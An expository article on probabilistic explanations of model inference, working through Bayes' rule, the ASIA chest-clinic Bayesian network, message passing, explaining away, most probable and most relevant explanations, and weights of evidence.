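# Probabilistic explanations of how machine learning models learn and reason

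## What a probabilistic explanation explains

A probabilistic explanation uses probability theory to account for a model's conclusion. It identifies the observations that moved the model towards that conclusion and the intermediate steps involved, or the training data that determined the model's numbers. The model may be a small network of medical facts, each with a number that a doctor supplied, or a language model with billions of weights that nobody set by hand. Every inference step in the small network has a stated meaning, so an explanation only has to report it well. For a neural network, researchers have to propose a probabilistic interpretation and then test whether it fits.

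People have wanted such explanations since the expert systems of the 1970s, which were programs meant to imitate human specialists. MYCIN, a medical program built from if-then rules, could list the rules behind a conclusion, and an experiment in the MYCIN project showed that physicians were very reluctant to accept a machine's advice without understanding how the machine reached it. *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks* (Lacave and Díez, 2002) reports that MYCIN's way of handling uncertainty proved inconsistent and could lead to wrong results. Bayesian networks, which matured in the 1980s, handle uncertainty soundly, but their inferences are harder to explain than a chain of rules because they follow the laws of probability rather than a specialist's train of thought.

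### Bayes' rule in log-odds form

Let H be a claim, such as "this patient has lung cancer", and let e be an observation. The prior is the probability of H before anyone takes e into account, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule reads:

P(H | e) / P(not H | e) = P(H) / P(not H) × P(e | H) / P(e | not H)

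The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the observation is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. Natural logarithms turn the product into a sum:

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + ln( P(e | H) / P(e | not H) )

Log-odds of zero mean an even chance, and negative values mean the claim is more likely false than true. The added term is the weight of evidence that e provides for H.

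If 5.5% of patients at a chest clinic have lung cancer, the prior odds are 0.055 / 0.945, or 0.058, and the prior log-odds are −2.844. Suppose 98% of patients with lung cancer and 5.97% of those without it have an abnormal X-ray. The likelihood ratio for an abnormal X-ray is then 16.4, and its logarithm is 2.799. Adding this to the prior log-odds gives posterior log-odds of −0.045, or a probability of 0.489.

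The chance that a patient with an abnormal X-ray has lung cancer is just under one half, much lower than people tend to expect from a test that catches 98% of cases. Of 10,000 patients, 550 have lung cancer, and 539 of these have an abnormal X-ray. Of the 9,450 without lung cancer, about 564 also have one. So 539 of about 1,103 abnormal X-rays belong to patients with lung cancer. *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language* (Hennessy, Bugarín and Reiter, 2020) cites a 1982 medical study by David Eddy in which respondents struggled with questions of this type.

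When a second observation arrives, the posterior from the first becomes the new prior. The second likelihood ratio must be conditioned on the first observation, so it is P(e2 | H, e1) / P(e2 | not H, e1). Computing each observation's ratio separately and adding the logarithms gives the right answer if the observations are independent both when H is true and when H is false. Often they are not, and then an observation that provides no evidence about H on its own can provide evidence when combined with another.

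### Bayesian networks and the ASIA clinic

A Bayesian network is a way of writing down the joint distribution of many variables without listing every combination of their values. It consists of a directed graph without cycles, whose nodes are the variables, and a table for each node that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. The joint probability is the product of the matching entries, one from each table:

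P(x1, …, xn) = P(x1 | parents of x1) × … × P(xn | parents of xn)

Much of the information in a Bayesian network's graph is in its missing arrows, because a variable, given its parents, is independent of every other variable that is not downstream of it. Lacave and Díez caution that an arrow has no causal meaning mathematically, and acquires one only where the parent influences the child through a real mechanism.

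The stock example comes from Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter (1988), in *Local Computations with Probabilities on Graphical Structures*, who invented a small diagnostic network for a chest clinic, now usually called ASIA. Shortness of breath may come from tuberculosis, lung cancer or bronchitis, from several of them at once, or from none. A recent visit to Asia makes tuberculosis more likely, and smoking is a risk factor for both lung cancer and bronchitis. A single X-ray cannot tell lung cancer from tuberculosis, so the network has an extra node, "tuberculosis or cancer", which is true if the patient has at least one of the two. Højsgaard (2012), in *Graphical Independence Networks with the gRain Package for R*, reproduces the tables of 1988:

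| Variable | Parents | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Visit to Asia | none | 0.01 |
| Smoking | none | 0.50 |
| Tuberculosis | visit to Asia | 0.05 after a visit, 0.01 otherwise |
| Lung cancer | smoking | 0.10 for smokers, 0.01 for others |
| Bronchitis | smoking | 0.60 for smokers, 0.30 for others |
| Tuberculosis or cancer | tuberculosis, lung cancer | 1 if either is present, 0 if neither |
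| Abnormal X-ray | tuberculosis or cancer | 0.98 if true, 0.05 if false |
| Shortness of breath | tuberculosis or cancer, bronchitis | 0.90 with both, 0.80 with bronchitis only, 0.70 with tuberculosis or cancer only, 0.10 with neither |

MultiBUGS's *Asia*, a worked example for a statistics program, uses the same values as the ASIA network, except that it treats the visit to Asia as known and so needs no prior for it. Eight yes-or-no variables have 256 joint combinations, which would require 255 separate numbers, but ASIA needs only fourteen and one logical rule. The smoking rows give a prior for lung cancer of 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.055, and the same calculation for tuberculosis gives 0.0104.

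### Factors and message passing

One could compute a posterior by multiplying all eight tables into a single table of 256 rows, removing the rows that contradict the observations and summing the rest. That table would be too large to store for a network of a few dozen variables. Message passing avoids building this table by summing locally.

The algorithm works on factors. A factor is a table that gives a non-negative number to each combination of values of some variables, and every probability table in a Bayesian network is one. Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments*, rewrite ASIA's tuberculosis table in this form: 0.05 for a visit with tuberculosis, 0.95 for a visit without it, 0.01 for tuberculosis without a visit and 0.99 for neither. Factors need not sum to one, and one can multiply them freely or sum a variable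 out of them. The algorithm places the factors and the variables as nodes in one graph, with an edge wherever a variable occurs in a factor, and sends messages along the edges. Each message is itself a small factor. The message from node A to its neighbour B is

μ(A→B) = Σ φ(A) × Π μ(C→A)

where φ(A) is A's own factor, the product runs over all neighbours C of A other than B, and the sum removes the variables that B does not share.

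Suppose we know only that the patient's X-ray is abnormal. The X-ray factor sends "tuberculosis or cancer" the message (0.98, 0.05), with the entry for true first and the entry for false second. Tuberculosis sends its prior, (0.0104, 0.9896), to the factor that holds the logical rule, which then sends a message to lung cancer. If the patient has lung cancer, "tuberculosis or cancer" is true with or without tuberculosis, so the first entry of that message is 0.98. If not, it is true only if the patient has tuberculosis, so the second entry is 0.0104 × 0.98 + 0.9896 × 0.05 = 0.0597, which is the 5.97% in the likelihood ratio. Lung cancer also receives (0.055, 0.945) from the smoking side. Multiplying the two messages entry by entry gives (0.0539, 0.0564), and dividing the first entry by the total gives a posterior of 0.489 for lung cancer.

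Now a further test rules out tuberculosis. The message from tuberculosis becomes (0, 1) up to scale, the message to lung cancer changes to (0.98, 0.05), and the product changes to (0.0539, 0.0473). The posterior probability of lung cancer rises to 0.533. The X-ray had raised the log-odds of lung cancer from −2.844 to −0.045, and the second result adds 0.177, bringing them to 0.132.

The local sums reduce the arithmetic even in a toy example. *Junction Trees and Message Passing*, a set of University of Oxford lecture notes, counts the operations needed for a related ASIA query, the probability of lung cancer given smoking, travel, X-ray and breathing. Local sums take 240 operations, compared with 1,504 for the direct method.

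Message passing is exact on graphs without loops, but ASIA has a loop if we ignore the direction of its arrows. The loop runs from smoking through lung cancer, "tuberculosis or cancer", shortness of breath and bronchitis back to smoking. The two posteriors above are still exact because shortness of breath has not been observed, and an unobserved variable with no outgoing arrows sends only constant messages. Once a doctor enters a value for shortness of breath, evidence travels round the loop, and message passing gives approximate answers and may fail to converge. Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter's algorithm gives exact answers by grouping variables into overlapping clusters that form a tree and passing messages between the clusters. No cluster in ASIA needs more than three variables, but clusters can grow large in densely connected networks, and the size of a cluster's table grows exponentially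 with the number of variables in it. Højsgaard notes that finding an optimal grouping is an NP-complete problem, so no fast general method is known.

### Why a correct posterior can baffle its reader

The figure of 0.533 follows exactly from the tables, but a reader may still be surprised that ruling out tuberculosis makes lung cancer more likely. No arrow joins the two diseases, and they share no cause. Before the X-ray they are independent, so ruling out tuberculosis would leave the probability of lung cancer unchanged at 0.055.

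An abnormal X-ray is either a false alarm or the effect of one of the two diseases, so ruling out one disease makes the other more likely. If the test had confirmed tuberculosis, the change would have been much larger and in the opposite direction. The probability of lung cancer would have dropped from 0.489 back to 0.055, because tuberculosis alone would account for the X-ray. When evidence for one cause of an observed effect lowers the probability of another cause, this is called explaining away.

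Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues (2020) give the general rule in *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness*. Two causes of a common effect become dependent once someone observes the effect or anything downstream of it. In ASIA, nobody observes the common effect "tuberculosis or cancer" directly, but the X-ray is downstream of it. Observing a common cause, by contrast, removes the dependence between its effects. A patient with bronchitis has a 0.07 probability of lung cancer, above the prior of 0.055, because bronchitis is evidence of smoking. For a patient who is known to smoke, the probability is 0.10 with or without bronchitis. In a chain of arrows, observing a variable in the middle also removes the dependence between the ends. Whether one fact is relevant to another therefore depends on what the doctor has already entered, and Hennessy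 and colleagues count conveying this to a user among the difficulties peculiar to Bayesian networks.

The arrows in a Bayesian network can also confuse newcomers, who easily take an arrow from disease to symptom for the direction in which information moves. Diagnosis goes the other way, from symptom to disease. In *Expert Systems and Local Computation*, Lauritzen (2011) derives the word "Bayesian" in the name from this backward reasoning. Evidence can also travel up one arrow and down another. The abnormal X-ray raises the probability that the patient smokes from 0.50 to 0.688, and through smoking it raises the probability of bronchitis from 0.45 to 0.506, although bronchitis has no effect on X-rays in this network. No arrows leave the X-ray, so following arrows forward from it can't explain the change.

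### What there is to explain

"Explain this result" can mean quite different things. Lacave and Díez sort explanation methods for Bayesian networks by whether they explain the evidence, the model or the reasoning.

Explaining the evidence means saying what caused the observations. The explanation is an assignment of values to the unobserved variables, usually the most probable assignment, and in medicine it amounts to a diagnosis. Explaining the model means describing what it contains before it receives any patient's data, for instance that bronchitis alone makes shortness of breath 80% likely. Developers need this to find mistakes, and Lacave and Díez mention that the builders of a medical network called HEPAR-II used displays of the model's contents to help debug it. Explaining the model can also teach novices about the domain. A practising doctor may have little use for it, and Hennessy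 and colleagues complain that many explanations meant for clinicians dwelt on the intricacies of the network.

Explaining the reasoning means showing how the system got from the observations to its conclusion, as the chain of messages did for 0.489 and 0.533. Lacave and Díez also include answers to two other questions. First, a user may ask why the system did not reach a result the user expected. For a patient who is short of breath after a visit to Asia, Højsgaard computes a probability of only 0.0995 for lung cancer and 0.811 for bronchitis. A doctor who had feared cancer can learn that bronchitis was common to begin with and is enough to account for the symptom. Second, a user may ask what the answer would have been under other observations. With a normal X-ray instead of the abnormal one, the probability of lung cancer would have been 0.0012.

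Machine learning calls for adding a fourth object to Lacave and Díez's scheme, the learning by which data produced the model. They note that a network's probabilities may come from databases, the literature or expert judgement, but their explanation of the model presents the probabilities without tracing them to their origin. The probabilities in ASIA can't be traced to patient records because the clinic is fictitious. But suppose the 0.10 for smokers had come from the records of 200 smokers, 20 of them with lung cancer. Deleting one of those 20 records would lower the entry to 0.0955 and the posterior after an abnormal X-ray from 0.489 to 0.478. An explanation of the learning would describe effects like these. For a neural network, whose individual weights mean little, explaining the learning may be more promising than explaining the model.

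### Faithfulness and understanding

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the process that produced the output. Whether it helps people understand the model is a separate question, which can be tested by checking what they can predict or correct after reading it. Lacave and Díez make a related distinction between description, which displays the knowledge base or intermediate results, and comprehension, which shows the user how each finding affects the conclusion.

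A printout of every message in the ASIA query would be entirely faithful, but most physicians would learn almost nothing from it. For example, it is true and complete to report that the logical rule sent lung cancer the pair (0.98, 0.0597), but this wouldn't help a physician care for a patient. Sevilla and colleagues remark that after message passing, even experts often find it hard to see how the evidence influenced the result.

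In the reverse case, the system might explain the rise from 0.489 to 0.533 with the sentence "Patients without tuberculosis are more prone to lung cancer." This is easy to understand, and a reader who believes it will correctly predict that the probability of lung cancer rises when a doctor rules out tuberculosis in a patient with an abnormal X-ray. But the network contains no such general tendency. Ruling out tuberculosis leaves the probability at 0.055 for a patient without an X-ray and lowers it slightly, from 0.00124 to 0.00122, for a patient with a normal one. Doctors who saw only abnormal X-rays would not notice that the explanation was wrong.

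Practical methods give up some faithfulness to the computation to be more readable, or the reverse. Sevilla and colleagues turn the flow of messages into short English sentences, in which an abnormal X-ray makes "tuberculosis or cancer" "strongly more likely". The quantity behind those words resembles a message, but they call its definition "purely heuristic" and rely on experiments to show that it stays close to what message passing computes. Readability also depends on the reader. Lacave and Díez would give a user who is familiar with prior odds and likelihood ratios a very different explanation than they would give other users. For a user with that background, the line −2.844 + 2.799 + 0.177 = 0.132 may be enough.

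## The hypothesis that best explains the observations

The usual explanation of the evidence in a Bayesian network is the most probable assignment of the unobserved variables. In its full form, the most probable explanation (MPE), it gives a value to every one of them:

MPE(e) = the assignment x of all unobserved variables that maximises P(x | e)

Often only some of the variables matter. A doctor who wants a diagnosis cares about the diseases and may not care whether the patient smokes. The maximum a posteriori assignment (MAP) covers a chosen set of target variables and sums over the rest:

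MAP(e) = the assignment m of the targets that maximises Σ P(m, r | e)

where the sum runs over all values r of the other unobserved variables. As *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (2021) notes, the MPE is a special case of MAP, the one in which every unobserved variable is a target.

### The cost of finding it

Scoring one complete assignment only requires multiplying one entry from each table, but there can be too many assignments to score them all. ASIA with one observation has 128, and a network with 100 unobserved yes-or-no variables has about 10^30. Message passing can find the MPE without listing every assignment if it takes maximums instead of sums, and this is exact on graphs without loops. In general, finding the MPE is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network.

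MAP is harder still, because scoring one candidate means summing over all the non-target variables. Park and Darwiche (2011), in *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations*, prove that MAP is complete for the complexity class NP^PP. A typical problem in PP is to decide whether more than half of all truth assignments satisfy a logical formula. NP^PP contains the problems whose solutions could be checked quickly with a hypothetical subroutine that answers such majority questions in a single step. *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence* (2022) calls problems of this kind "highly intractable".

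Park and Darwiche also show that MAP remains NP-complete on polytrees, which are networks without loops even when the arrows' directions are ignored. Single posteriors and the MPE can be easy to compute on such networks. MAP requires both summing and maximizing, and the sums have to come first because changing the order can change the answer. No efficient method can guarantee a good approximation on polytrees either.

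These results concern the worst case, and Park and Darwiche's own approximations, which carry no guarantee, were accurate in many of their experiments. But with a large diagnostic network, the "best explanation" a program reports may only be the best one it found. *Finding dissimilar explanations in Bayesian networks* (2018) shows that finding an alternative that ranks almost as high as the best explanation, but differs enough from it, is at least as hard as MAP.

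### Lung cancer in the most probable explanation

ASIA is small enough for an exact answer, but that answer can still mislead. Given only an abnormal X-ray, the probability of lung cancer is 0.489, so its absence is slightly more likely. The table compares the most probable complete assignment with lung cancer to the most probable one without it.

| Variable | With lung cancer | Without lung cancer |
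|---|---|---|
| Visit to Asia | no: 0.99 | no: 0.99 |
| Smoking | yes: 0.50 | no: 0.50 |
| Tuberculosis | no: 0.99 | no: 0.99 |
| Lung cancer | yes: 0.10 | no: 0.99 |
| Bronchitis | yes: 0.60 | no: 0.70 |
| Tuberculosis or cancer | yes: 1 | no: 1 |
| Abnormal X-ray | yes: 0.98 | yes: 0.05 |
| Shortness of breath | yes: 0.90 | no: 0.90 |
| Product | 0.0259 | 0.0153 |

The assignment with lung cancer is the most probable explanation (MPE). Dividing its joint probability by the probability of an abnormal X-ray, 0.1103, gives a posterior of 0.235, compared with 0.139 for the competing assignment. The MPE also includes bronchitis and shortness of breath, although nobody has asked the patient about either.

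The two results are consistent because patients without lung cancer vary more. About 91% of patients with lung cancer smoke, so their cases concentrate on a few assignments, and the best one accounts for 48% of their probability. Patients without lung cancer are split almost evenly between smokers and non-smokers, and the best assignment accounts for only 27% of their probability.

The same effect occurs with a smaller set of variables. Among the patients with abnormal X-rays counted earlier, 564 don't have lung cancer and 539 do, so if lung cancer is the only target, the MAP is "absent". If tuberculosis is also a target, the MAP becomes "lung cancer, no tuberculosis", even though the patient and the network are the same. The 564 split into 468 false alarms and 96 cases of tuberculosis, while 533 of the 539 have lung cancer alone and are now the largest group.

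*Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems* (Chajewska and Halpern, 2013; first appeared in 1997) repeats a starker example by Judea Pearl, who introduced the MPE. Given a patient's symptom, there is an 80% chance that the patient is perfectly healthy and a 20% chance that the patient has a fatal disease. The modeller then adds eight equally likely holidays that the patient might take next year if healthy. Each combination of health and a holiday now has a probability of 10%, so the fatal disease, at 20%, becomes the most probable explanation of the symptom.

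### Ranking hypotheses by a Bayes factor

An obvious repair is to let an explanation leave variables out. But posterior probability can't then choose between explanations of different lengths, because leaving out a variable never lowers the probability of what remains. Yuan, Lim and Lu (2014), in *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks*, therefore change the score as well. Their Most Relevant Explanation assigns values to any non-empty subset of the targets, and it is the assignment with the highest generalised Bayes factor:

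GBF(x; e) = P(e | x) / P(e | not x)

Here "not x" covers every alternative to x. This is the likelihood ratio of x, and its logarithm is the weight of evidence. A hypothesis therefore does not score higher just because it was probable before the observations.

With the three diseases as targets, lung cancer scores 16.42 for an abnormal X-ray, the likelihood ratio from the first worked example. Tuberculosis scores 9.69 and bronchitis 1.25. Yuan and colleagues use a scale by the statistician Harold Jeffreys, on which a score between 10 and 30 is "strong" and one between 1 and 3 is "barely worth mentioning". Bronchitis scores above 1 only because it is evidence of smoking.

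Adding an irrelevant detail to a hypothesis lowers its score. Adding "no tuberculosis" to "lung cancer" leaves P(e | x) at 0.98. But the alternatives now include patients who have both diseases, and 98% of them have abnormal X-rays too, so the denominator rises and the score drops to 16.27. The MAP for the three diseases, lung cancer with bronchitis and without tuberculosis, scores only 11.9. Yuan and colleagues prove that when the evidence has made a hypothesis more probable, adding a variable that is independent of the evidence, given the hypothesis, always lowers the score.

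Their method also does better than MAP when a modeller refines the network. In an example by Solomon Shimony, a man whose prior probability of being healthy is 0.8 comes back alive from his holiday. If the network has a single value for "hiking", the MAP explanation is that he was healthy and went hiking. If the modeller divides hiking into 100 equivalent trails, the MAP explanation becomes that he was unhealthy and stayed at home. The Most Relevant Explanation is "healthy" in both versions, with a score of 1.34.

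A list of the highest-scoring hypotheses can be repetitive. For an electrical circuit with four gates that may be defective, the top four hypotheses all include failures in gates B and C and differ only in what they specify about the other two gates. Yuan and colleagues remove a hypothesis if it extends another that scores at least as well, or if some extension of it scores higher. The next entries on the list are then two different faults, one in gate A alone and one in gates B and D together.

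The Bayes factor does not fix the original problem, however. "Lung cancer" is still more likely false than true, and a doctor who reads that it is the most relevant explanation, with "strong" support, could easily assume the opposite. The gap between support and probability is much wider in an example from Chajewska and Halpern. A bag holds 100 coins, of which 99 land heads nine times out of ten and one lands tails nine times out of ten. Someone draws a coin and tosses it, and it lands tails. The Bayes factor for the tails-biased coin is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so it is the Most Relevant Explanation, but its posterior probability is only 0.083. The most probable explanation is a heads-biased coin, at 0.917, even though the toss lowered that probability from 0.99.

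The two answers address different questions, so I would not call either wrong. A doctor deciding on treatment needs the posterior, while someone asking what could have produced such a surprising result may want the Bayes factor. A system that labels one of them the "best explanation" should show the other beside it.

The search also becomes larger because each yes-or-no target can be true, false or left out, which gives 26 candidates for three diseases and about 200 trillion for thirty.

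### What the hearer already knows

Whether a statement explains something to a person depends on what they already know. Chajewska and Halpern take an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, in which people ask why Mr. Johansson has lung cancer. Someone who knows about the dangers of asbestos needs to hear that Johansson worked with it for years. A close friend, who already knows about his job, needs to hear that 70% of people who work with asbestos develop lung cancer.

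On Gärdenfors's definition, X explains a known fact E to a hearer if the hearer does not already know X and

P⁻(E | X) > P⁻(E)

where P⁻ stands for the hearer's probabilities with the knowledge of E taken out. In a Bayesian network, that means entering all the observations except E.

Chajewska and Halpern object that this allows too much. "The X-ray is abnormal and a coin landed heads" would explain an abnormal X-ray perfectly, because it contains the thing to be explained. A symptom would also explain the disease that causes it. They therefore require an explanation to consist of part of a causal mechanism and the values of variables that come before E in that mechanism. The speaker can leave out the mechanism if the hearer knows it.

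In ASIA this condition excludes bronchitis and shortness of breath as explanations of the X-ray, since neither is upstream of it. Chajewska and Halpern compare the remaining candidates on two numbers, the explanatory power P(E | X) / P(E) and the prior probability of X. One explanation ranks above another if it is at least as high on both and higher on one. Lung cancer and tuberculosis each have an explanatory power of 8.9, and lung cancer ranks higher because it is more common. Smoking has an explanatory power of only 1.4 but a prior of 0.5, so neither it nor lung cancer ranks above the other, and the doctor has to decide which number matters more. Neither of the two kinds of coin ranks above the other, for the same reason. Chajewska and Halpern think their ordering leaves too many pairs undecided.

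Chajewska and Halpern also have trouble with "either-or" explanations, which they exclude. ASIA contains a variable for "tuberculosis or cancer", which has the same explanatory power as either disease and a higher prior, so it would rank above both even though it is less useful as a diagnosis. They say they have no principled rule for when a modeller should add such a variable.

Their most useful distinction may be between explaining a fact and explaining a belief. Wet grass can explain why somebody believes it rained last night, but not why it rained. Likewise, lung cancer may explain an abnormal X-ray, while the X-ray explains why the system raised the probability it assigns to lung cancer. The MPE, MAP and the Most Relevant Explanation are all attempts to explain the fact. Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition of explanation is likewise causal and relative to what the hearer knows.

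### Explanatory gain and the user's own model

For simplicity, Chajewska and Halpern assume that the user knows whatever the system knows, and they admit that this is unrealistic. Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024), in *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, give the user a separate model. They work with logical statements that carry weights, where a higher weight means greater certainty, and they measure an explanation ε of a fact φ by its explanatory gain:

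G(ε, φ) = log2( P(φ | ε) / P(φ) )

This gain is the logarithm of Chajewska and Halpern's explanatory power. Vasileiou and colleagues take it from the statistician I. J. Good. If a premise raises the probability of a fact from 0.73 to 0.88, its gain is 0.27. An explanation that logically implies the fact raises the fact's probability to 1, so it has the greatest possible gain even if the explanation itself is improbable.

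To correct for this, Vasileiou and colleagues add a term for the probability of the explanation and call the total its explanatory power, in a different sense from Chajewska and Halpern's:

EP(ε, φ) = G(ε, φ) + γ × P(ε), with γ between 0 and 1

In one of their examples, two explanations both imply the fact and have a gain of 0.25, but one has a probability of 0.68 and the other 0.80. With γ = 0.5, their totals are 0.59 and 0.65, so the more probable explanation ranks higher.

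This works as a tie-breaker but is otherwise a weak correction, because the added term can never exceed 1 while the gain has no upper limit. In the coin example, the tails-biased coin has a gain of 3.06 and ranks first for every permitted γ, despite its prior of 0.01. Good's original formula instead adds γ × log2 P(ε), which penalises improbable explanations much more heavily. It puts the heads-biased coin ahead when γ is 0.5, at −0.12 against −0.26, but the tails-biased coin ahead when γ is 0.4. The ranking therefore depends on the value of γ, which someone has to choose because probability theory does not supply it.

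The user's model matters most when the user holds a belief that conflicts with the explanation. Vasileiou and colleagues illustrate this using only letters, but their example can be restated in medical terms. A system has the information that a patient smokes, that smoking puts the patient at risk of heart disease, and that the patient runs marathons. The user is fairly confident that the patient runs marathons and that the patient can't be both a marathon runner and a smoker. The user assigns a probability of 0.5 to the patient being at risk of heart disease.

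The explanation "The patient smokes, and smoking puts the patient at risk" would raise that probability to 1 if the user accepted it, but the user gives it a probability of only 0.09. A model-reconciling explanation therefore has two parts, the statements that the user should add and the beliefs that the user should give up. Here the user should give up the belief that the patient can't be both a runner and a smoker. If that belief is false, the probability of the added statements rises from 0.09 to 0.5. The total gain is 1 for the change in the fact's probability plus 2.47 for the change in the explanation's probability.

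Vasileiou and colleagues assume that the system's model is correct and that the system already has probabilities for the user's beliefs. They leave learning those probabilities to future work. The first assumption seems more worrying to me, because if the system is wrong, the same procedure would have the user give up a true belief.

### Proofs instead of lists

*Explaining Explanations in Probabilistic Logic Programming* (Vidal, 2024) starts from a different objection, that a list of values does not show the reasoning that led to the conclusion. A probabilistic logic program consists of if-then rules, some of which have random outcomes. In Vidal's example, a person with a positive PCR test has covid with probability 0.9. An unprotected person who has had contact with a covid case gets covid with probability 0.4 and flu with probability 0.3. Other rules cover masks, vaccination, age and vulnerability.

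A possible world fixes one outcome of every random rule for each person the rule applies to. The probability of a statement is the total probability of the worlds in which it is true, and the most probable explanation (MPE) is the most probable of those worlds.

Suppose someone asks why person 1 has covid. The most probable world includes choices about person 3's mask and vaccination, which have nothing to do with the question. Keeping only the choices that a proof needs removes these, but leaves an unordered set, so a reader can't tell which step led to which. There may also be several proofs, and the most probable world doesn't always extend the most likely one.

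Vidal presents the proofs as trees, with the conclusion at the root and the reasons for each step below it. There are two proofs that person 1 has covid. The first rests on a positive test and has a probability of 0.9. The second, with a probability of 0.147, is that person 1 had contact with person 2, who has covid, and was not protected. Both proofs can hold in the same world, so their probabilities can't simply be added, and the probability that person 1 has covid is 0.915.

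Negative statements such as "not protected" make such trees hard to read, because many combinations of choices can make them true. For example, person 1 was not protected because they wore no FFP2 mask and were either unvaccinated or both vulnerable and not young. An earlier approach would give each combination its own branch, producing twelve branches for this one statement. Vidal uses a single branch and labels it with a logical expression that covers all the combinations. If the programmer supplies a phrase for each kind of statement, the tree can be printed as English sentences joined by "because".

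One of those sentences is that person 2 has covid because the PCR test was positive. By Chajewska and Halpern's distinction, the test is a reason to believe that person 2 has covid, while the contact is a cause of person 1's infection, but "because" is used for both. The tree follows the direction in which the programmer wrote the rules. If someone wrote ASIA as a program of this kind, with rules running from causes to effects, the proofs of lung cancer would mention whether the patient smokes but not the X-ray, the observation that raised the probability from 0.055 to 0.489.

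## How much each observation moved the conclusion

The weight of evidence measures how far an observation E moves the log-odds of a claim H. It can depend on what the observer already knows, so the full notation includes background knowledge G:

W(H : E | G) = ln( P(E | H, G) / P(E | not H, G) )

where the colon stands for "provided by".

Good (1985), in *Weight of Evidence*, derives the formula from three requirements. The weight should depend only on how probable the evidence is if the claim is true and how probable it is if the claim is false. The final probability of the claim should depend only on the weight and the initial probability. Weights should also add up. Only the logarithm of the likelihood ratio meets these requirements, apart from the choice of unit.

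Good rejects the simpler method of subtracting the old probability from the new one. Rises from 1/2 to 3/4 and from 3/4 to 1 are both differences of 1/4, but the second removes all doubt. In log-odds, the first rise is 1.10 and the second is infinite.

Alan Turing used these weights in the 1940s to help break the German navy's Enigma cipher. He measured them in decibans, each equal to about 0.23 in natural logarithms. Good thinks a deciban is about the smallest weight of evidence that people can perceive. The abnormal X-ray's weight for lung cancer, 2.80, is 12.2 decibans.

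### When weights simply add up

Good compares a fair die with a loaded one that lands on six a third of the time. A six is twice as probable with the loaded die, so it adds 0.69 to the weight of evidence that the die is loaded. Any other result is 4/5 as probable with the loaded die, so it subtracts 0.22. Five throws with exactly two sixes therefore add a total of 0.72, whatever the order of the throws.

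The sum is exact because the throws are independent whether the die is loaded or fair. A naive Bayes classifier similarly assumes that its features are independent given the class. Each feature value then has one fixed weight, and the classifier's output in log-odds is the prior plus the sum of the weights. The prior and the list of weights therefore give a complete and accurate account of the calculation.

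Some pairs of observations in ASIA meet the condition. For example, once we know whether a patient has lung cancer, smoking provides no further information about the X-ray. Smoking therefore has a weight of 0.647 for lung cancer whether the doctor enters it before or after the X-ray. For a smoker with an abnormal X-ray, adding the weights of the two observations to the prior log-odds gives −2.844 + 0.647 + 2.799 = 0.602, or a 0.646 probability of lung cancer.

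Now suppose a clerk enters the same abnormal X-ray twice, once from the radiologist's report and once from a referral letter that quotes it. A naive Bayes classifier would add 2.80 both times and arrive at a probability of 0.940 instead of 0.489. Good (2003), in *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence*, gives the rule that holds whether or not the observations are independent:

W(H : E1 and E2) = W(H : E1) + W(H : E2 | E1)

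Once we know the first entry, the second is certain with or without lung cancer, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and its weight is 0.

### One observation with two weights

The general rule always gives the right total, but the separate weights depend on the order of the observations. For the patient with an abnormal X-ray and no tuberculosis, if the doctor enters "no tuberculosis" first, its weight for lung cancer is 0, because the two diseases are independent before the X-ray. The X-ray then has a likelihood ratio of 0.98 / 0.05 and a weight of 2.98. If the doctor enters the X-ray first, it has a weight of 2.80, and "no tuberculosis" has a weight of 0.18. In both cases, the total is 2.98 and the posterior is 0.533.

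The X-ray's weight changes because the comparison group changes. Among all patients without lung cancer, 5.97% have abnormal X-rays, and some of these patients have tuberculosis. Excluding the tuberculosis patients lowers the figure to 5%, so an abnormal X-ray becomes slightly stronger evidence of lung cancer.

A gap of 0.18 hardly matters, but the gap can be as large as the weight itself. Suppose the test had confirmed tuberculosis. If the doctor enters the X-ray first, it counts as strong evidence for lung cancer, with a weight of 2.80, and tuberculosis then cancels it with a weight of −2.80. If the doctor enters tuberculosis first, both weights are 0, because a patient with tuberculosis has a 98% chance of an abnormal X-ray with or without lung cancer. Kyrimi and colleagues note this order dependence in a display by David Madigan and others that computes a weight each time the user enters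 a finding.

"The X-ray contributed 2.80" is therefore incomplete unless we also say what else the doctor had taken into account. Sometimes the order is part of the question, for example when a hospital wants to know whether a tuberculosis test is worth doing after an abnormal X-ray. For this patient, a negative result moved the log-odds of lung cancer by 0.18, less than one deciban. But the order in which someone typed in the findings is irrelevant to why the final probability is 0.533. Good suggests that people who weigh evidence should imagine it arriving in a different order.

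One could also report the interaction between the weights, which is the part that belongs to neither observation alone. Good mentions such interactions. For the X-ray and "no tuberculosis", the weights are 2.80 and 0, with an interaction of 0.18. For the X-ray and confirmed tuberculosis, the interaction is −2.80. Reporting interactions leaves nothing out, but ten observations can have 1,013 of them, too many to read.

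### Removing, adding and averaging

Most methods give each observation a single score, which requires choosing what to compare the observation with. The table shows scores for three such choices, in log-odds of lung cancer.

| Observations | Score for | Added alone | Removed from the full set | Averaged over orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal X-ray, no tuberculosis (total 2.98) | X-ray | 2.80 | 2.98 | 2.89 |
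| Abnormal X-ray, no tuberculosis (total 2.98) | No tuberculosis | 0 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Abnormal X-ray, tuberculosis (total 0) | X-ray | 2.80 | 0 | 1.40 |
| Abnormal X-ray, tuberculosis (total 0) | Tuberculosis | 0 | −2.80 | −1.40 |
| Abnormal X-ray entered twice (total 2.80) | Each entry | 2.80 | 0 | 1.40 |

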